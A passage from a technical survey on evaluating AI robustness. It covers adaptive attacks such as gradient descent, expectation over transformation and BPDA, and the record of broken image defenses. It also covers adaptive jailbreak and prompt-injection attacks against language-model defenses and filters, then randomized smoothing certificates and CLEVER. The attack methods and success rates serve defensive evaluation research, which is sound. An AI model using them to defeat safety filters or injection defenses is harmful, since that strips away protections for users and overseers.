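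The theorem also leaves its constants unspecified, and with the constants that appear in its proof, the proof does not cover even one changed pixel at the image size used in the experiments. One step requires roughly $6\sqrt{kt/n} \le 0.38$. The handwritten digits have $n = 784$ pixels, and the defense kept $k = 40$ coefficients, so $t$, the number of changed pixels, would have to be below 0.08.

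The evidence that the classifier was robust therefore came from experiments. On small pictures of clothing, an existing attack that changed 30 pixels reduced accuracy from 88.5 to 24.8 percent, and the recovery step raised it to 83.1 percent. A stronger attack reduced accuracy from 87.8 percent to zero, and recovery raised it to 85.7 percent. Both attacks targeted the network without the recovery step. Bafna and colleagues also considered an attacker who targets the whole defense. They thought it unclear how anyone could do this, because they believed the recovery step had no gradient, and they suggested random starting values as further protection. They left the randomness out of their experiments because "current attacks were not designed to reverse engineer our defense".

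Tramèr and colleagues found that every part of the recovery step did have a gradient. They joined the recovery step and the classifier into one program and ran the stronger of the two attacks on it. The attack succeeded after changing a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for a network with no defense. This result did not contradict the theorem, which did not cover the label.

### How to attack a whole defense

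Attacks on image classifiers mostly repeat one small step, known as projected gradient descent:

$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big).$$

Here $L$ measures the model's error on the correct label $y$, $\alpha$ is the step size, and Proj moves the image back inside the allowed bound if the step took it outside. An adaptive evaluation applies this step to the complete defense, from the raw image to the final label. Many defenses contain components that are random or lack a useful gradient, and attackers have a standard technique for each case.

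Expectation over transformation deals with randomness. If a defense applies a random transformation $r$ to the image before the classifier, the gradient from a single draw leads to an image that fools the model only for that draw. The attacker instead follows the gradient of the average error, estimated from $m$ draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(r(x), y)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x L(r_j(x), y).$$

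One defense randomly resizes each image and pads it with zeros. Its designers attacked a small, fixed set of these random patterns and measured 32.8 percent accuracy under that attack. They dismissed an attack on the full range of patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged over fresh random patterns and reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the model in all ten trials. Another defense randomly switches off units in the network, and averaging over ten random draws at each step of the attack was enough to defeat it.

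Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, deals with steps that have no useful gradient. Rounding is an example, since a tiny change to the input usually leaves the output unchanged. The attacker runs the real defense forward to get its true output, but replaces the troublesome step with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. If the step $g$ only cleans the image, so that $g(x) \approx x$, the attacker can pretend on the way back that $g$ does nothing:

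$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. Using the smooth function for both the forward and backward passes is much less effective, because the attack then targets a different model.

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros (0.66 becomes 1111110000). Its designers built a special attack for this format, which reduced the model's accuracy to 50 percent. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the defense with BPDA, replacing the encoding's hard jumps with ramps, and reduced accuracy to zero.

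### Checking that more effort never helps the defense

An attacker with more steps, more knowledge or a larger bound can do everything that a weaker attacker can do. Accuracy should therefore never rise as the attack gets stronger. If it does, the attack has got stuck, and the measured accuracy is too high. Athalye and colleagues list several signs of this:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack.
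- An attack without access to the model succeeds more often than one with full access.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.
- A much larger bound does not raise the success rate.
- An attack with no bound at all still fails on some images.

The designers' own results sometimes contain these signs. In their original tests, thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, kept 80 percent accuracy under a full-access attack but only 67 percent on attacked images made on a different model. The BPDA attack reduced accuracy to 30 percent, below the roughly 50 percent that adversarial training achieves alone.

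Another defense combined many small classifiers through an error-correcting code and reported nearly 40 percent accuracy on ten classes when an attacker could change every pixel by up to half its range. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every picture into the same gray square, so no classifier can beat the 10 percent expected by chance. The designers had cited the reported results as evidence that their gradients were sound. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the defense's accuracy from a reported 57 percent to less than 5 percent at a bound of 0.031, about 8 steps out of 255.

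### The record for image defenses

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine uncertified defenses accepted that year at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The designers of all nine argued that their defenses were robust against an attacker with full access to the model. The study excluded two other defenses because they came with proofs. Seven of the nine worked by making gradients useless to the attacker. The study's new attacks reduced accuracy to between 0 and 9 percent for six of these and to 55 percent for the seventh. The other two defenses used forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not overturn their designers' claims.

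Designers then began to test their own defenses against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that almost none did so in 2017, a third in 2018, and nearly all by 2020. They still broke the thirteen defenses in their study with existing techniques. Often the designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without adapting it to their own.

Complexity also made one of the thirteen defenses look stronger than it was. The defense combined three networks and four scores, and standard attacks had little success against it. But only one of the four scores mattered, and an attack on that score alone reduced accuracy to less than 5 percent. The defense was also so random that it misclassified an unaltered image 5 to 10 percent of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the defense misclassified it.

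Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, studied nine defenses that adjust the image or the network afresh for every input. These six faced changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Defense | Reported accuracy | Re-measured accuracy | Same model without the defense | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer based on stable differential equations | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times |
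| Cleaning guided by an attack detector | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times |
| Counter-attack on all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |
| Boosting the model's confidence | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| Reversal using image structure | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |
| Cleaning by self-supervision | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |

Four of the six made an already robust model slightly worse. The first is especially relevant here because its designers based it on a theory about the stability of differential equations, according to which small disturbances die out as a computation settles. They tested it partly with images that AutoAttack had made against the plain model. By default, AutoAttack returns the original picture whenever it fails, so most of the "attacked" images were unaltered. When Croce and colleagues also kept the altered images that had failed to fool the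 plain model, the apparent gain disappeared.

Several of these defenses had been tested mainly on images optimized against the plain model, much as RandEC was tested only on suffixes optimized against its filter. Switching to a direct attack lowered accuracy by about 5 points for the reversal defense, 12 points for the detector-guided one, and 47 points for the self-supervised one. Because the drops vary so much, readers have no standard correction to apply to a detection rate from a test without a direct attack.

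Adversarial training has held up over time. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as robust in tests, though it takes a lot of compute for large models and its robustness does not carry over to other kinds of attack. A defense without a proof can therefore earn some trust by surviving years of serious attempts to break it, but a new heuristic variant has no such history.

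### The record for language models

Language-model researchers have repeated much of this history. Nasr and colleagues, who defeated twelve defenses in October 2025, consider current testing practice worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier. Besides Prompt Sandwiching, their targets included MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions. Attacks on it succeeded 2 percent of the time on a static benchmark and 96 percent of the time when they were adaptive. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed every time. PIGuard, a detector of planted instructions, did better than the other detectors, but 71 percent of attacks still got through.

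Tests of a defense called MELON show separately how much attackers gain from a stronger search and from knowing the defense. MELON runs the model twice, once with the user's request and once with a dummy task, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions both times. A strong search succeeded 76 percent of the time without any information about MELON, and 95 percent of the time once the attacker knew how it worked. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases, while human participants in a public competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

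Studies from 2026 mostly also find that adaptive attacks succeed more often than static ones, though the size of the gap varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* compares the highest success rates of static and adaptive attacks, averaged over several defenses. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average was 21.7 percent for static attacks and 41.8 percent for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points. Both gaps are far smaller than those that Nasr and colleagues found, but the two studies used different attacks and tests. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that nobody can rank language-model defenses in general, because their designers make different assumptions about the attacker's access and budget.

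Progress against one attack may also be weak evidence of progress against another. According to *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the Fable 5.1 update reduced the success rate of one adaptive search on child-safety prompts from 10.17 to 5.49 percent, but made the model about ten times more vulnerable to persuasion.

Attack results contain errors too. Researchers often use a language model to judge whether an attack has produced a harmful answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such judges with human labels and finds that the judges perform on average no better than chance on attacked outputs. Some reported gains in attack strength may therefore come from the judge's mistakes. Nasr and colleagues avoided this problem by checking their successful attacks by hand.

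A low attack success rate can still be accurate for the attacks that a defense's designers ran, but it is a mistake to treat it as the rate for all attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) re-tests several published jailbreak defenses against an informed attacker. It presents its results as the outcome of a harder test than the designers had set, without calling them a correction.

### Automated adaptive attacks

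Adaptive attacks used to require an expert's time, which helps explain why designers skipped them. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues stressed that such attacks "cannot be automated", because each defense had needed its own. Language-model agents can now do some of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) asked agents to break image defenses without help. The best combination of agents broke 87 percent of defenses written as exercises and 37 percent of those taken from real research code. The agents tested included Claude Opus 4, which is now several generations old.

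*Claudini* (2026) uses AI agents to design attack algorithms. Against a safety filter from OpenAI, the best new algorithm succeeded on up to 80 percent of dangerous requests, while existing algorithms stayed below 50 percent. Against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, the new algorithms succeeded every time, compared with 82 percent for the best earlier automated method. The paper proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for testing a defense.

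Automation weakens the argument for heuristic variants. It produces new attacks quickly and easily, so a test against last year's attacks goes out of date sooner. It also gives designers less reason to leave adaptive testing to others. Even so, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most security tests of AI agents still use a fixed attack strategy.

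### When weak or costly attacks are the realistic ones

A defender might reply that few real attackers are experts with a cluster of processors. Most people who try to jailbreak a chatbot paste in something they found online, and a defense that stops them has some value. Nasr and colleagues accept this for detectors, which they consider useful against unsophisticated attackers as part of a larger system. The argument is strongest where one successful attack does little harm and the defender can notice and block repeated attempts. For example, a company that filters rude messages in a game may reasonably prefer RandEC to a slower check.

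Testing against existing attacks is a weaker substitute for the proof where one successful attack is serious, because attackers share what they find. Kumar and colleagues note that a single adversarial suffix can work for several harmful requests and on several models. One skilled person can therefore do the search once and give the result to thousands of people who could not have found it themselves.

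Another argument for heuristic variants is that attacking them takes more computation. The adaptive attack on RandEC sketched earlier would take roughly 20 times the computation of the static one. Athalye and colleagues argue that if an attack takes one second against one defense and ten seconds against another, the second defense is no more robust. Nasr and colleagues allow that the computation an attack requires can protect a system, as it does in cryptography, but only when it exceeds what current technology can deliver, which a day on a cluster of graphics processors does not.

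That may be too strict for a defender whose attackers have few resources, since a tenfold increase in the effort an attack takes would deter some of them. But measured effort has the same weakness as measured robustness. The easiest known attack gives only an upper limit on the effort needed, and a better method can lower that limit at any time. In cryptography, estimates of this effort rest on problems that many people have tried for decades to solve faster. No comparable work supports the estimates for a new heuristic variant.

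### When an adaptive attack fails

Failing to break a defense with a serious adaptive attack is much better evidence of robustness than failing with an old attack, but it still gives no lower bound. Nasr and colleagues write that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". For the detector-guided image defense, the designers built an adaptive attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector, but it did no better than the ordinary one. Croce and colleagues then used a plainer attack on the whole defense and brought its accuracy below that of the unprotected model.

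Similar caution applies to recent defenses that have withstood testing. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a defense enforced outside the language model, so planted text cannot persuade the model to ignore it. The static attack succeeded 4.2 percent of the time and the adaptive attack 2.6 percent. The result is encouraging but preliminary, because it comes from only three runs. An adaptive attacker could always fall back on the static attack, so the lower figure suggests either noise or a weak adaptive attack.

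The largest of these failed attacks comes from *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), in which an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from nine configurations. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary program code, which checks the model's answers, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But one program generated all of those attacks, and a different attacker may use attacks that this program would never generate. If they had been independent random draws from everything an attacker might try, the true success rate would be below 0.02 percent with 95 percent confidence. The filter's code is fixed and fairly simple, however, so someone could try to prove which outputs it blocks.

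## Randomized smoothing with fewer samples or with noise chosen for each input

Randomized smoothing began as a heuristic, and proofs came later. Cao and Gong in 2017 and Liu and colleagues in 2018 proposed defenses that classify noisy copies of an image, but they proved no guarantees. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues then proved the first guarantee, using inequalities from differential privacy. Bai Li and colleagues proved a stronger one, and Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that can be proved from the votes alone. Their theorem assumes a vote over infinitely many noisy copies, with the same noise distribution for every image. Real systems use a limited number of copies, and some choose the noise distribution separately for each image.

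### The theorem and the algorithm

For any classifier $f$ and Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise level, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr[f(x+\varepsilon) = c], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose $f$ gives the answer $A$ with probability at least $p_A$ and every other answer with probability at most $p_B$. Then $g$ also returns $A$ for every image closer than

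$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

in $\ell_2$ distance. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so a probability of 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. Cohen and colleagues simply set $p_B = 1 - p_A$, which gives $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. At a noise level of 0.5, a $p_A$ of 0.84 yields a radius of 0.5 and a $p_A$ of 0.99 yields 1.16.

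The proof compares noisy copies of the original image with noisy copies of the attacked image. An attack of size $r$ shifts the distribution of copies by $r$ without changing its shape. Among all classifiers that return $A$ with probability $p_A$ on copies of the original, the shift lowers that probability most for the one with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the shift. In this worst case, the probability falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. A guarantee for any larger radius would be false for this classifier, so no proof that uses only the vote shares can give one.

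Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. The certification algorithm therefore estimates it:

1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most common answer as the candidate.
2. Classify a large new batch, usually 100,000, and count how often the candidate appears.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound, a number that exceeds the true $p_A$ in at most 0.1 percent of runs.
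4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius that follows from the bound. Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs a new batch because the answer that won the first batch may have received extra votes by chance, and counting the same votes again would include that excess.

A system that needs an answer but no radius can use a shorter procedure, which abstains when the leading answer is not far enough ahead of the runner-up. On ImageNet at a noise level of 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12 percent of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each, 4 percent with 1,000 and 1 percent with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can force abstentions by moving an image almost to the edge of its radius, where the vote is nearly tied.

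### What fewer samples cost

The most favorable outcome is a unanimous vote. If the true probability of $A$ is $p$, then $n$ votes all agree with probability $p^n$. With a failure probability $\alpha$, the lower bound on $p_A$ after $n$ unanimous votes is therefore $\alpha^{1/n}$, and the radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n}).$$

For a noise level of 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.001, the formula gives these values:

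| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

With nine copies, the bound is below one half even if all nine agree, so the algorithm always abstains. Going from 100,000 copies to 100 cuts computation by 99.9 percent and reduces the largest possible radius by about 60 percent. The certificate is still correct with 99.9 percent probability. Using 100 copies may be a good choice for a user who worries only about small changes.

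If a programmer puts the raw share of votes into the formula instead of the confidence bound, ten votes out of ten give $p_A = 1$ and an infinite radius. With 99 votes out of 100, the raw share gives a radius of 1.16, while the confidence bound gives 0.67.

The errors are frequent as well as large. If the true $p_A$ is 0.6, the correct radius at this noise level is 0.13. But in 38 percent of runs, a vote over ten copies gives $A$ at least seven votes, and the raw share then yields a radius of at least 0.26. For a classifier with a flat boundary, all of those radii are too large, so the failure probability is 38 percent instead of the stated 0.1 percent.

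### A radius from many votes for a system that uses few

A developer can also calculate the radius correctly with 100,000 noisy copies, then quote it for a running system that votes with ten. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, point out that the certificate applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, which always gives the same image the same answer. The running system is a random approximation of that classifier, so its answer can change from one call to the next. The paper reports sample sizes in the literature from 100 to 100,000.

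The theorem shows how much the difference can matter. An image with 100,000 unanimous votes at a noise level of 0.5 has a radius of 1.91. If an attacker changes the image by $r$, the theorem guarantees only that the probability of $A$ is at least $\Phi((1.91 - r)/0.5)$. The table gives the worst case this allows, in which all the wrong votes go to one other class.

| Size of the change | Guaranteed probability of $A$ per vote | Wrong majority, 11 votes | Wrong majority, 101 votes |
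|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 96.5% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
| 1.5 | 79% | 1.4% | Under 0.001% |
| 1.8 | 58% | 28% | 4% |

All three changes are inside the certified radius, and the ideal classifier is correct on each of them. The 11-vote system may be wrong on the largest one 28 percent of the time, and an attacker who submits that image three times would then have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

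A designer can fix this by reporting a smaller radius. If each vote has at least an 87.5 percent probability of going to $A$, an 11-vote majority is wrong at most 0.1 percent of the time. The theorem guarantees this probability out to a distance of 1.33, so the system can report a radius of 1.33 with a total failure probability of 0.2 percent, provided that attackers cannot predict its noise. The system could instead abstain on close votes, as Cohen and colleagues do, but attackers could then cause abstentions.

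In experiments, using fewer noisy copies of each image seemed to help the defense. Maho and colleagues tested three attacks against a smoothed network on 200 ImageNet photographs. The attacks received only the final label and made up to 2,000 queries per photograph. The adversarial images they found were at least 30 times farther from the originals than the certified radii. All three attacks did worse when the system used fewer noisy copies, because each locates the boundary between two labels by binary search, and random changes in the label send the search to the wrong place.

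This is weak evidence for voting with few copies. The attacks rely on the classifier returning the same label each time it is given the same input, so the randomness may only have disrupted them, as it disrupted earlier attacks until researchers averaged over the noise. Maho and colleagues also counted an image as adversarial only if the system misclassified it with a probability of at least one half. An attacker who can retry needs a much lower probability, and can find images that reach it inside the certified radius.

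### One noisy copy and a guarantee on average

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) reduce the certification step to a check on a single noisy copy of the image, and they state that this changes the guarantee. The check approves an image if the model's confidence on the noisy copy exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 unlabeled images. Only images that the full certificate does not cover can lead to a false approval, so they choose the lowest threshold at which the check rarely approves noisy copies of these images.

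The false-approval rate has to stay below a limit, 5 percent in their experiments, even after an attack of size $r$. The shifted-cloud argument limits how much an attack can raise the rate, so they calibrate to a stricter level on unattacked images:

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.05) - r/\sigma\big).$$

At a noise level of 0.5, this is 2.7 percent for a radius of 0.14, 0.4 percent for a radius of 0.5 and 0.08 percent for a radius of 0.75. The calculation also adds one imaginary failure to the count as a safety margin, so with 500 images the estimated rate is always at least 0.2 percent, and no threshold can qualify at a radius of 0.75. A heavier calibration, with thousands of noisy copies of each image, did reach that radius on a larger model.

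On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the full certificate used 1,950 noisy copies of each image and covered 70 percent of images. When the check used only one noisy copy, 56 percent of images passed. Both methods used 50 further copies to choose the label. The gap widens with the radius. At 0.5, the full certificate covered 55 percent of images, and 29 percent passed the one-copy check.

The 5 percent is an average over images and calibration sets, so it does not apply to any particular image or class. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that the rate can be higher for rare classes. The 5 percent is also a share of all images, including those the check does not approve. If the check approves 56 images in 100, up to five of those approvals, or about 9 percent, may be wrong. Above all, the average depends on the unaltered images coming from the same source as the calibration images. An attacker who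 can choose which photograph to alter may pick one on which the check is unreliable. Zargarbashi and colleagues exclude this attacker and suggest uses that tolerate some error, such as auditing large datasets.

They also test a combination that runs the full certificate whenever the quick check rejects an image. It covered 72 percent of images, more than the full certificate alone, with an average of 779 copies per image. Its coverage is higher because it includes images that the quick check approved without a valid certificate. The combination therefore has only the average guarantee, even though most of its computation goes into certificates that are individually sound.

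### Noise chosen separately for each image

A single noise level suits some images badly, because an image far from any decision boundary could tolerate heavy noise while one close to a boundary needs light noise. More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognize. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, the best noise level was 0.25 for a radius of 0.5 and 1.0 for a radius of 3. Raising the noise from 0.25 to 1.0 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 67 to 44 percent.

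In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) search for the noise level that gives each image the largest radius. They start from a standard value, estimate the radius on noisy copies, and adjust the noise in the direction that increases the radius. They then apply Cohen and colleagues' formula at the chosen level. This raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 without retraining the network, from 40.1 to 47.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 49.0 to 53.6 percent on ImageNet.

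The formula does not justify certified radii when the noise level is chosen separately for each input. The theorem assumes the same noise distribution around the original image and its neighbor, so it shows what a classifier with noise level $\sigma$ would predict at the neighbor. But the system may choose a different noise level for the neighbor. If it does, it uses a different smoothed classifier, which the certificate does not cover. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) describes this as a continuing soundness problem in methods that adapt their noise to the input.

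Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) give a counterexample in two dimensions. The base classifier outputs 1 inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and 0 everywhere else. At the point (50, 0), adding more noise keeps increasing the certified radius, because the circle takes up a tiny part of the plane. A noise level of 20 already certifies the output 0 within a radius of about 77, which includes the origin, 50 away. But if the search at the origin starts from a noise level of 0.25, less noise gives a larger radius, so the search moves toward zero noise. Nearly every noisy copy then stays inside the circle, and the system outputs 1 at the origin, which contradicts the certificate from (50, 0).

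The theorem remains true in this example. A classifier with noise level 20 would output 0 at the origin, but the system does not use that classifier there.

Far smaller differences in noise cause trouble for images, which have thousands of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and Gaussian noise over that many values has almost the same length every time. At a noise level of 0.5, the length is about 27.7 and rarely differs from that by more than 1. At 0.475, it is about 26.3. A classifier that answers $B$ whenever the noise is shorter than 26.6 and $A$ otherwise would answer $A$ on more than 99.9 percent of noisy copies at 0.5, but $B$ on about 79 percent at 0.475, even though the image is the same.

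Súkeník and colleagues turn this into a general limit. If $\sigma_0$ is the noise level at the certified image, $\sigma_1 < \sigma_0$ the level at its neighbor, and $N$ the number of dimensions, then the vote shares cannot certify the neighbor whenever

$$\log\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_0^2} + 1 - \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_0^2} < \frac{2\log(1-p_A)}{N}.$$

For CIFAR-10 and a $p_A$ of 0.999, this rules out every pair of points for which $\sigma_1/\sigma_0$ is below 0.953, however close together they are. For ImageNet, with images of 256 by 256 pixels, the threshold is 0.994. Meeting the threshold is necessary but not sufficient, because points a useful distance apart need noise levels that are closer still. Below the threshold, the votes provide no guarantee, but an adversarial example may not exist, since a real network may behave much better than the imagined one. A separate search for each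 image that depends on random draws is unlikely to choose a noise level within half a percent of those chosen for nearby inputs.

### Remembering earlier answers

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a later version of their paper and add a memory. The system stores every image it has classified, along with its label and certified region. If a new image falls inside a stored region but would get a different label, the system gives it the stored label and shrinks its region to fit inside the old one. If the new image lies outside the stored regions but its own region overlaps one with a different label, the system trims the new region. No two certificates in the memory can then contradict each other.

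The answers now depend on the order in which images arrive. In the two-dimensional example, if (50, 0) comes first, the memory causes the origin to get the answer 0. If the origin comes first, it keeps the answer 1, and the system trims the region around (50, 0) to a radius of about 49. Súkeník and colleagues observe that an attacker could exploit this by choosing what to send early. They also note that the memory keeps growing, and that two phones running the same classifier can give conflicting answers unless they share their memories.

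The memory also protects an altered image only if the system has already seen the original. An attacker normally submits only the altered image, so no stored region covers it, and the system may classify it differently from how it would have classified the original. The ordinary smoothing certificate holds whether or not anyone submits the original.

In their experiments, Alfarra and colleagues never found overlapping regions with different answers, so the memory changed none of the reported radii. This result offers limited reassurance because test images are far apart, whereas an attacker looks for a conflict close to one image. Súkeník and colleagues illustrate the check's weakness with a deliberately absurd method that gives every CIFAR-10 test image a radius of 4 or 5. The regions would probably not overlap, so the memory would accept radii that no calculation supports.

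### Adapting the noise without losing the proof

Súkeník and colleagues build a sound alternative in which the noise level changes very slowly from one input to another. They base the level on an image's average distance from its nearest training images, and prove that it changes by at most about 1 or 2 percent per unit of $\ell_2$ distance, depending on the setting. This leaves little room to adapt the noise to each image. The certificate allows for the highest and lowest levels that any nearby input could have. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the method improved on fixed noise when the base level was 0.12 or 0.25, but generally did worse at 0.5. They could not run it on ImageNet because the calculation becomes numerically unstable.

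Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, allow much larger differences between images by requiring the noise to be constant near each one. A first smoothed classifier chooses a noise level from a short list, and the smoothing theorem certifies that its choice is the same everywhere within some radius $R_\sigma$. A second smoothed classifier labels the image at the chosen level and has its own radius $R_c$. Any neighbor closer than both radii gets the same noise level, so the ordinary theorem applies to it, and the certified radius is

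$$R = \min(R_\sigma, R_c).$$

Súkeník and colleagues' limit does not apply here, because it concerns neighboring inputs with different noise levels, and neighbors within the certified region share the same level. Outside that region, the level can change by any amount.

Either stage can fail, and the total failure probability is at most the sum of the two stages' probabilities, even if the failures are related. Sun and colleagues therefore give each stage half of the permitted total. The additional stage increases computation by about 60 percent. On CIFAR-10, at radii from 0.5 to 1.0, their certified accuracy was 15 to 20 percent higher, in relative terms, than that of earlier methods with input-dependent noise. The method keeps no memory of earlier inputs, so the certificate does not depend on them.

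Noise can also safely depend on a feature the attacker cannot change. Altering pixel values does not change a picture's resolution, so Cohen and colleagues' theorem already covers noise that depends on resolution. Text is harder because inserting or deleting words changes its length. *AdaptDel* (2025) smooths text by deleting random parts of it at a rate that varies with the input, and derives a new certificate that remains sound when an attacker's edits change that rate.

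A more general approach returns to differential privacy, where the first proof came from. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, divide the noise between two steps:

1. Add noise to the image, and let a network use this noisy copy to give each pixel a weight between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply the original image by the weights, add new noise, and classify a combination of the two noisy results.

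The weights depend on the image, so an attacker can influence them, but only through the noisy copy from the first step. Privacy theory has an exact rule for the total influence of several noisy steps, even when later steps depend on earlier ones. Two steps with noise levels $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ have the same radius formula as a single step with the level $\sigma$ given by

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}.$$

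Two steps at 0.71, for example, are equivalent to one step at 0.5. Alfarra and colleagues' search also uses the image repeatedly before the final vote, but their radius formula does not account for this repeated use.

The benefit comes from ignoring irrelevant pixels. If the weights remove three quarters of a picture and leave the rest unchanged, the second step needs only half as much noise for the same guarantee against an attacker with a per-pixel limit. This benefit disappears under an $\ell_2$ limit, because the attacker could concentrate the whole change on the remaining pixels.

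Lyu and colleagues saw the largest gains on tasks they had designed so that many pixels were irrelevant. One task was to judge whether a person's mouth is open in photographs where the mouth's position varies. At a noise level of 0.5 and a per-pixel limit of 0.004, certified accuracy rose from 45.0 to 79.3 percent. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, with the same noise level and a limit of 0.001, it rose only from 48.9 to 50.5 percent. The second step increased the time to certify a small CIFAR-10 picture from 12 to 26 seconds.

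## Estimating a robustness bound from samples: the CLEVER score

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, as a measure of robustness that does not depend on any particular attack and can handle large networks. Unlike randomized smoothing, which uses samples to estimate a share of votes, CLEVER uses them to estimate a maximum, and no number of samples can rule out a higher value between the sampled points.

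### Margin divided by slope

A classifier gives every class a score and answers with the highest. The margin $g(x)$ is the winning class's lead over a rival. Suppose that near an image $x_0$ the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. This number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant, and it limits the effect of any change $\delta$:

$$g(x_0+\delta) \;\ge\; g(x_0) - L\,\|\delta\|.$$

The rival class therefore cannot outscore the predicted class while $\|\delta\|$ is below $g(x_0)/L$. With a margin of 3 and an $L$ of 6, no change smaller than 0.5 can switch the prediction to that class. The smallest such ratio over all rival classes is a certified radius. If $L$ is valid only within a distance $R$ of the image, the certified radius cannot exceed $R$.

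A large margin does not protect a network if it falls steeply as the input changes. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots the margin of an ordinary network around one CIFAR-10 picture. The margin falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07.

### How CLEVER estimates the slope

One run of backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, gives the slope at a single point. $L$ is the steepest slope in the whole region, and an exhaustive search for it is infeasible when an image has thousands of pixel values. CLEVER estimates it in four steps:

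1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball around the image and compute the length of the margin's gradient at each.
2. Keep the largest of the 1,024 values, and repeat for 500 batches.
3. Fit a curve to the 500 maxima and take its upper end-point as the estimate of $L$.
4. Divide the margin by this estimate. If the result is larger than the radius of the ball, return the radius instead.

The third step relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If the rescaled maximum converges to a distribution as the sample grows, that distribution has one of three shapes. Only the reverse Weibull has an upper end-point, so Weng and colleagues fit that one. The fitted end-point can lie above every sampled value, which partly corrects for samples usually missing the steepest point.

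The theory does not fit the many networks that use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The gradient of such a network is constant within each of many small regions, so its length takes only finitely many values. The maximum of a large enough sample then equals the true maximum, and none of the three shapes applies. The Weibull shape may still fit well in practice. For every network and type of target, a statistical test rejected it for fewer than 7 percent of images. But a good fit to the sampled maxima is evidence only about the parts of the ball that the samples reached.

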